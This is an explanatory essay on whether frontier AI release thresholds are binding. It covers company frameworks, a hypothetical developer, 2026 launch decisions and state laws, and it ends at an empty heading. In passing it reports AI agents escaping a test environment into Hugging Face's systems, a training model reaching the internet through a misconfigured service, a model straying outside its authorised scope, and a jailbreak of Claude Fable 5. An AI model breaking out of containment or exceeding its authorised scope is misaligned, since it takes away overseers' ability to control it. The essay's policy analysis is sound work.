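# Binding release thresholds for frontier AI models, and how outsiders can verify them

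## Release thresholds and what makes them binding

A release threshold is a finding, specified in advance, that means an AI developer must not launch a model, or must not launch it without stated safeguards. The term applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most thresholds concern dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Regulators of medicines and aircraft have long been able to keep products off the market over safety findings, but AI developers have mostly written their own thresholds and applied them to their own products. This leaves open whether a threshold can stop a launch the company badly wants, and how outsiders could tell that it had.

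### How a frontier model reaches the public

A developer trains a frontier model by running a very large computation for weeks or months. The computation adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers on which its behaviour depends. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Further training turns a raw checkpoint into a model that follows instructions, uses tools and refuses some requests. "The model" is therefore a set of related files, and a test result applies to the file that the testers ran.

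Developers can start testing a model well before its training ends. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), Anthropic committed to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods), and also every three months. It aimed for tests that would trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. A model that falls just short of triggering one test can then grow fourfold in effective compute before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level, so training can continue during testing.

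After that, people start using the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, where models run in sealed-off computing environments; internal deployment, where employees use them for practical work; and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. External deployment often begins with a limited release to selected customers or vetted researchers, followed by a general release to anyone who signs up. Both count as releases because people outside the developer can use the model. Some developers also publish the weights for download, and no one can recall them afterward.

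### Thresholds and test scores

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and states how the developer will respond if a model crosses one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The common elements it lists include conditions for halting development, a testing schedule, oversight arrangements, and a procedure for updating the policy.

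A threshold is usually a description of what a model could do in the world rather than a pass mark, and developers compare test results with that description, as METR explains. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. No test measures that directly, so if a model answers 80% of a set of virology questions correctly, someone still has to judge whether it could significantly help such a person.

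A model's score depends on elicitation, which is how hard testers try to bring out its full abilities. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may fail a test it could otherwise pass. Anthropic's 2023 policy addressed this by counting any ability that further training could bring out for less than 1% of the original training cost.

Some thresholds come close to a plain measurement. In the same policy, Anthropic defined early signs of autonomous self-replication as a 50% success rate on a list of tasks. Compute thresholds, which count the computation spent on training, are even easier to measure, but they track risk loosely. The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published by the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes them as an imperfect proxy.

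### Where the idea came from

According to Anthropic, the non-profit Alignment Research Center first suggested policies of this kind. Anthropic published its own in September 2023 and describes itself as the first major AI company to do so. It explained the need with a comparison to cars. If each new model of car might develop a dangerous power that nobody had designed, such as sudden supersonic speed, the manufacturer would have to keep checking for new powers and plan what to do if it found one.

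Anthropic originally committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models became too capable for its safety measures, though it has since loosened that commitment. It also promised to arrange its finances so that it could afford a pause. Under this first version of the policy, when a model triggered a test, Anthropic would first analyse whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write new tests and update the policy before resuming training. This was reasonable because early tests were bound to raise false alarms, but it also meant that the company could respond to a crossed threshold by setting a new one, provided its board agreed.

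Eight months later the idea became an international promise. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), published by the UK government. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories also agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold.

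The commitments were voluntary, and the text attaches no penalty to breaking them. Companies were to take input from their home governments "as appropriate", and they could change their approach if they publicly explained why. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments and said they would obviously need to be accompanied by regulation. Governments made a softer pledge at Seoul, where 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. After the French summit, organisers were still asking how to stop companies from gaming the measurements and what anyone should do once a model crosses a threshold, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the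 OECD's AI site.

### Five questions that decide how binding a threshold is

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected its nearest commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints", by which it seems to have meant that they would be hard to meet. There is a stricter sense of the word. A threshold is binding if the person who wants to launch cannot waive, reinterpret or rewrite it alone and without penalty. Whether a given threshold passes that test depends on the answers to five questions:

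1. Who writes the threshold?
2. Who measures the model against it?
3. Who decides whether the launch goes ahead?
4. What happens when time runs out without an answer?
5. What follows a breach?

An invented developer, Larch, plans to launch a model on 1 March. Larch has declared that it will not release a model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. It tests for this on twenty simulated networks, and ten or more break-ins cross the threshold. On 15 February its staff finish the test, in which the model broke into eight networks. Then an engineer notices that in five of the twelve failures the model had used up its computing allowance partway through. The true count could be from eight to thirteen, and a rerun with a larger allowance will take until 8 March.

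#### The threshold as a company promise

As the author of its promise, Larch can change it. The chief executive may need the board's consent, as at Anthropic. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy) propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting an oversight trust. Reinterpreting the promise is easier than rewriting it. Someone has to judge whether Larch's twenty simulated networks were "well-defended", and at Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Officer's job includes making such judgements.

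A developer can also rewrite its rules at an awkward moment without acting in bad faith. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might meet the company's threshold for critical cyber capability. On the same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains the threshold. Such a rewrite may well make the rules stricter, but outsiders can't tell from the timing alone.

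Larch's own staff ran the test and chose the computing allowance that spoiled it. An outside tester might have chosen differently. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, argues that independent evaluators can check a company's claims and choose which risks to look for without the company's conflicts of interest. But a tester invited by Larch can only report a number, and the chief executive still decides whether to release the model.

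Anthropic and OpenAI both leave these decisions to company leadership. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the company's periodic risk reports and on any deployment plans that follow from them. They inform the board and the trust afterwards, but need prior approval from both when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors' models already pose. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

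On 1 March, the rerun is still unfinished. Larch promised not to release a model that had crossed the threshold, and the only completed count is eight, so it can launch without breaking the letter of its promise. This is probably the most neglected of the five questions, because a framework can look strict without covering it. Outside review may come too late to help. Anthropic asks external reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a risk report, but they receive it only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move the external review ahead of the board's.

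On 8 March the rerun gives eleven, which puts a model already on sale over the threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a procedure for released models whose abilities the tests had understated. The company would stop adding new customers, check whether existing uses amounted to an emergency, and if they did, add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly. Larch might do the same, or less. It could lose staff and customers over the episode, but no one can order it to withdraw the model.

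#### The same threshold as a legal rule

Suppose instead that a legislature or regulator writes the figure of ten into a rule. Larch can lobby against it but cannot change it in the last two weeks of February. A public laboratory or a licensed tester runs the test and sets the computing allowance, and a public official makes the decision.

What happens on 1 March depends on how the law is drafted. Under prior approval, a launch is unlawful until a public authority approves it. Larch therefore waits for the rerun, which gives a count of eleven, and the model stays off the market until Larch can show that its safeguards are good enough. But a legislature worried about slow officials might instead allow any launch to proceed thirty days after the developer files its papers, unless the authority objects. If Larch filed on 30 January and the authority has not objected, it launches on 1 March,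 as it did under its own promise.

The penalty also has to be chosen carefully. A regulator that can order the model off the market can undo at least part of the harm. If the regulator can only impose a fine, the fine has to be larger than what Larch gains by launching early, or Larch will treat it as a fee.

Some thresholds combine law and voluntary commitment. A law can require a company to publish a threshold and keep to it, but leave the company to write the threshold, do the measuring and make the decision. Such a law settles only the fifth question. For example, OpenAI keeps its voluntary Preparedness Framework as the foundation, and its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. Knowing whether a threshold is voluntary or required by law is therefore not enough to judge how binding it is. A legal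 rule with a generous default and a small fine may hold back a launch less than a company promise that the board takes seriously.

### Applied and withheld

Now suppose Larch does not launch the model and announces that it held it back for safety reasons. An outsider might want to confirm two separate claims.

One claim is that Larch applied the threshold. This means that testers ran the declared test on the checkpoint Larch would have shipped, made a serious effort to elicit its capabilities, and compared the count with ten, and that the result determined the decision. The evidence for this is in test logs, records that identify the checkpoint, and the minutes of whoever made the decision.

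The other claim is that Larch had a finished or nearly finished model and withheld it from everyone outside the company because of a safety finding. This is harder to show, because most of it concerns something that did not happen. A model missing from the public price list might still be running for a few partners, or it might return under a new name after a little more training.

Either claim can be true while the other is false. If the count is eight on a sound test, Larch has applied its threshold and may release the model. If Larch delays the launch because it is short of chips but its press office cites safety, the public has no access, but the threshold did not cause the delay. OpenAI says it has held back models "like GPT‑6.1 Astra" when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Anyone can check whether a product of that name is on sale, but its absence would not show which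 finding led OpenAI to hold the model back, on which checkpoint, or against which threshold. A developer's own staff may also still be using a model that it has withheld from release.

### Three views on who should decide

Some people think developers should keep the launch decision, because they know their models best and can change their tests as fast as the models change. Others think developers should decide under published rules, with outsiders checking that they follow them. A third group thinks a public authority should have the power to block the launch of any frontier model.

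Actual proposals do not always fit one of the three views. President Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might otherwise catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report. That argument favours leaving the decision with companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asks for legislation that would include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. Those measures fit the second view. He would also let the government block models it judges unsafe, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) reports, and that fits the third. Hours after he published, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared capability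 limits that a model could pass only after its developer had proved its safeguards adequate. They left open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

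## The case for leaving launch decisions to developers

The case for leaving launch decisions to developers rests on four practical claims: developers know their own models best, can act within days, can replace a badly drawn threshold, and pay for false alarms out of their own revenue. The case doesn't require anyone to trust a chief executive more than a public official. Each claim has some merit, and events in 2026 bear on all four.

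### Knowledge, speed and revision

Testing a model well requires access that only its developer can grant. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities at the model's highest settings, on a version that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available. Even then, it treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. An outside tester could do the same work, but only after the developer built that version and handed it over.

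Developers can also stop quickly. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited a misconfigured network service and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology site that summarised the company's account. OpenAI has also built a control system that can cut off the output of research models within 35 seconds of a stop order. An agency that works from filed documents would probably be unable to act that fast.

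Karnofsky (2024) gives the best-argued version of the claim about revision in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He argues that the main risks of AI are still speculative and poorly understood, so early regulation could be ill-conceived and get in the way of progress, but that waiting for research to mature could take decades and might mean tolerating a lot of risk in the meantime. He therefore proposes that companies publish rough promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will take that precaution", try them, notice what goes wrong, and revise them. He compares such a promise to a minimum viable product, a crude first version that a company releases to learn from it.

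Karnofsky admits that promises made this way will often be vague and poorly justified. He suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list the key open questions and eventually resolve them. This is a fair way to judge companies because they can fail it. He doesn't oppose law in principle, but he wants policymakers to encourage fast revision instead of setting detailed rules too early.

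Recent events partly support his view. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote that the older company frameworks had been good for their time but had focused on the deployment of finished models, not on what happens during development, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). If Altman is right, a law copied from those frameworks in 2023 would have focused on the wrong stage, and a legislature would probably have taken longer to correct it than a company would to correct its own framework.

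Other opponents of legal limits worry more about the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his view that the regulator becomes the single point of failure, and that large companies with many lawyers end up writing rules that keep newcomers out. A chief executive with the last word on a launch is also a single point of failure, but because there are several developers, one company's mistaken refusal keeps only one model off the market, while a mistaken regulator could block them all.

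Spreading launch decisions among companies makes the public less likely to lose a useful model but more likely to get a harmful one. If five developers can each build a dangerous model, and each decides alone, one bad decision is enough to release it. People should therefore prefer many deciders if they think the worst outcomes are mild and reversible, but not if they think those outcomes are catastrophic.

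President Trump's argument is about staying ahead of China and has little to do with who understands the models. In September 2026 he summed it up as "whoever wins AI, wins", according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*. But three months earlier, his administration had taken a leading American model off the market.

### Claude Fable 5 and the price of a false alarm

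Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government placed both under export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers on a way to jailbreak Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), the jailbroken model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

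The government's order caused the suspension. It covered foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it complied by shutting both models down for everyone.

Anthropic thought the order was a serious overreaction. It said that other public models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that the jailbreak had not unlocked Mythos's stronger cyber abilities. The company said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*, 2026). It also complained that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The firm knew of no earlier American use of export controls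 of this kind.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier, a separate AI system that screens prompts for the reported jailbreak and sends suspect requests to an older model. Anthropic claims the classifier blocks the jailbreak in more than 99% of test cases. Mythos 5 returned only for a limited number of vetted American organisations.

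This is the best recent example of the harm a false alarm can do, if it was one. Hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product for nearly three weeks over a weakness that, on Anthropic's account, added little to what rival models could already do. But it is weaker evidence for leaving decisions to developers than it looks, because Anthropic had judged its own safeguards good enough for launch, and within days the government had a report of outsiders getting past some of them. The government also acted three days after the launch, so developers are not the only ones who can act quickly.

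Much of the damage came from the government's decision to use export controls, which depend on nationality, not on whether a model is dangerous. The government also hadn't announced a threshold in advance, so Anthropic had no standard to test Fable 5 against. This is a good argument against improvised orders, but a legal threshold set in advance, with a known test, would have avoided at least some of the trouble.

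### Who decides inside OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, the process starts with automated tests. For each test, the company decides in advance what score would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model did or did not cross the threshold, or ask for a deeper study. The scores alone don't determine its decision, because it also weighs other evidence, such as how sound the tests were.

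If a model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews its safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones or a different kind of launch. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The listed options don't include advising against a launch. OpenAI seems to have designed the process mainly to work out how to launch a model safely, which is reasonable but different from deciding whether to launch it.

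The company's leaders make the final decision, and the group that advises them has never been very independent of them. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* reports that under the first version of the framework, in 2023, the chief executive appointed the group's members for year-long terms. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee, which appears to leave room for decisions that neither of them sees. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and they can report suspected violations.

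Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer hold the equivalent power, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust above them. The company set up the trust as an independent body to hold it accountable, partly by appointing directors, which works only if the seats are filled. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* cites a TIME report that the trust was due to appoint three of five directors by November 2024. In May 2025 Anthropic's website still listed only four directors, and the company had not answered a question about this when Obsolete published.

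### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two threshold levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, for example, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI promised that if a model reached Critical, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. That standard did not exist yet, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far.

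That update was still unfinished in August 2026, when Astra showed signs of reaching Critical. OpenAI paused the Astra work that failed its new, stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had also paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. (In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results.)

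On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. It also said that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold*. The company then released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with restricted access to its cyber features. Crossing the framework's highest threshold led to extra security, delays to parts of the model's development and a narrower launch, but it did not prevent the release.

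OpenAI doesn't appear to have breached its framework, which allows the release of a Critical model once the safeguards are good enough. Its leaders, though, had to decide what "good enough" meant while they were preparing the model it would apply to. They may have decided well, but outsiders had no earlier standard to compare the decision with.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. The model, also rated Critical, was built to find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI, as reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, its researchers used the model to find 81 unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. They also used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, of which 588 were previously unknown. If these figures are roughly right,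 a rule that barred the release of every Critical model would have left defenders without a good tool. Releasing such a model only to vetted customers looks like a sensible compromise, provided the vetting works.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Straying outside authorised scope is not one of the capability thresholds in the 2025 framework. However, one safeguard OpenAI may rely on is a claim that the model can be trusted to follow instructions, and this behaviour would undermine that claim. Company judgement therefore seems to have done more to stop the launch than any threshold declared in advance.

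On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers got better at catching misuse, and some launches slipped. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety work. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research to improve later ones.

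Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted Anthropic's pretraining delay. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Defenders of company discretion have this kind of caution in mind, because no threshold required the delay and a narrow legal rule might never have produced it.

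It also shows the weakness of discretion. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on a software blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that the company alone decides when its safety work is finished. The only outside check is the legal risk of making a false statement in the October filing for its stock market listing, where Anthropic told prospective investors that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The post therefore infers that the schedule did change in some way. Meanwhile, Anthropic had released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, three weeks before the essay appeared.

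### How the promises changed

Developers say they need to revise their thresholds because they learn as they go. Some of their revisions fit that description better than others.

Anthropic's policy sorts precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which get stricter as models become more dangerous. In 2023 the company committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including both the abilities that would call for ASL-4 and the tests that would give early warning of them. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete found that the policy then in force described the ASL-4 abilities in general terms but did not include the detailed warning tests.

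Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It pointed to the old versions on its website. A marked-up copy there discussed the change, but the main version history did not explicitly mention it. A spokesperson also denied that the company could change its commitments at any time, citing its process for approving changes.

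These are decent answers to a charge of secrecy, but they don't do well on Karnofsky's test. Anthropic had set itself a deadline for working out how to tell that a model is approaching ASL-4, which was a key open question. The revision removed the deadline and left part of the question open. However, Anthropic adopted the more demanding ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 without being sure that the model needed them, which a company determined to cut corners would not have done.

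A larger change followed in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the original pledge to pause. The current policy also lets the company's leaders consider the risks that competitors' models already pose.

OpenAI has had a similar clause since 2025. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

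The logic is reasonable, because strict safeguards on one more model protect hardly anyone if a dangerous ability is already freely available elsewhere. But the more harm a careless rival has already made possible, the easier it becomes to argue that OpenAI's own release adds little. And a promise to keep stronger safeguards than the rival's doesn't require much if the rival has none. In the worst case, every other developer judges its safeguards against those of the least careful one.

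### When competitors do not stop

Anthropic faced this problem before it had a policy. In the summer of 2022 it finished training the first Claude, and Amodei decided to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it, partly because he feared setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Amodei's decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*. He told the magazine he suspected the decision was right but said it was "not totally clear-cut".

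Amodei's answer to the problem is what he calls a race to the top. When a recruit picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect among customers and in the media. The effect is real and may explain why other developers copied Anthropic's framework so quickly. It probably works best for practices that are cheap to copy. A rival can publish a framework cheaply in a few months, but it would lose sales by matching a long delay.

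Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to stay near the front to improve other developers' safety practices, but that doing so also speeds up the race. He thinks this trade-off is bad if even the best current safety practices are inadequate. He also notes that Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely, but doesn't explain how he would find out. Because the promise doesn't specify what finding would make him stop, it is not a release threshold.

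A company can delay a few releases to keep its promise, but it would soon lose its lead if its rivals kept going. Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over the nearest American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese developers. Anthropic had already held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei has said that this probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months.

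Developers kept releasing models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Signs of competitive pressure appeared earlier too. Obsolete cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. It also quotes a safety researcher who predicted that voluntary rules would work only until companies got close to human-level AI, when competition would take over.

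Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's essay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. Investors may reward caution, or they may have thought six weeks too short to matter. The rise might also mean very little, because a major index provider was adding the stock that day and index funds had to buy it.

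The companies no longer claim that promises are enough. Amodei writes that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. OpenAI complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). It wants shared thresholds so that careful developers don't fall behind. These statements are somewhat more credible because they come from the people who would lose discretion, although an established company may also gain from rules that bind its rivals.

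So far, company promises have produced delays of weeks or months, at times the companies chose. None of the decisions described here shows a developer permanently cancelling a launch because it had crossed a threshold it declared in advance. Amodei says developers can't coordinate a slowdown without an exemption from American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. OpenAI had asked lawmakers whether a joint pause would be illegal, according to a Wired report relayed by Infobae. Altman says each developer can start alone, without waiting for an exemption or a new law, and he has welcomed independent auditors as one way to earn public confidence, according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

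## The case for published rules checked from outside

A second group would let developers decide whether to launch a model, but would legally require them to publish a safety framework and follow it. Outsiders would check that they complied. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report.

Like Karnofsky, they worry about regulating both too early and too late. He wants companies to experiment first, but they would make a company's promises enforceable while those promises stand, and have the company disclose evidence that legislators can use to write better rules. Companies would still design the safeguards, and public bodies would have the power to check their claims.

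The slogan comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, in 2024 and then convened the group that wrote the report. The state later turned the group's recommendations into law as SB 53.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

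The framework must describe how the company sets and tests thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the company chooses how high to set each one. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping its developer's control. The framework must also cover how the company reviews test results when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house.

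By the time it releases a model, the company must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. No official has to read the report before the release. Sharing the model with selected customers counts as a release, but sharing it with evaluators does not.

Suppose Larch's break-in test is part of a framework under SB 53. On 1 March, with the rerun unfinished, Larch can still publish its count of eight and launch the same day. But SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If Larch's report leaves out the five attempts that ran out of computing allowance, the company may be breaking the law. The law therefore gives Larch a reason to disclose what the engineer found, which its own promise did not.

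Larch can also change the threshold. If a company makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. On a plain reading, Larch could raise its threshold from ten break-ins to twelve on 28 February, launch on 1 March, and publish the new version and its justification on 30 March. Outsiders could then examine the dated change and the stated reason, but customers would already have been using the model for four weeks.

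The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A company at the law's $500 million revenue cutoff takes in that much in less than a day. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed both to address opponents' objections, according to a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The law does not let the state delay a launch or withdraw a model, so the state can only punish a breach afterwards.

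### Incident reports and whistleblowers

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it kills or injures someone, so the attack on Hugging Face probably doesn't qualify on that ground, although hundreds of agents took part. It might qualify as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it.

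SB 53 doesn't provide for inspections of a developer's records. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Protecting whistleblowers therefore matters a great deal.

SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and pass those reports to their directors every quarter.

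These rights belong only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Larch engineer who noticed the failed runs probably has them if safety testing is part of the job, but a contractor who noticed the same thing does not, because legislators removed contractors from the bill. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises the late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. "Illusion" goes a bit far, since an older state law still protects other employees who report that their employer has broken the law. But people who see a company bending a threshold may not know which law protects them, and some will keep quiet.

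### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and borrows much of SB 53. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

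The bigger difference is that New York is setting up offices to administer its law. A new unit in the state's Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT, oversees large developers and can write regulations, so it may be able to tighten some details without a new statute. It shares enforcement with the attorney general, according to the law firm Davis Polk. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an AI unit on 17 November 2026. A new state centre at Binghamton University will evaluate AI systems independently and help DIGIT review the frameworks companies submit.

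New York will have people whose job includes reading the frameworks critically, which may make a company hesitate to submit a bad one. But these reviewers won't control the launch date. The duties listed in National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* include publishing a report before or at release, but not waiting for state approval.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements and adds annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. An annual audit will usually find a breach months after the launch. It may still improve release decisions, because executives who expect an auditor to read their records have a reason to keep good ones and to avoid decisions they can't defend. Like the other two state laws, SB 315 appears to rely on finding and punishing breaches afterward, not on a power to stop a launch.

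### Who audits the auditors

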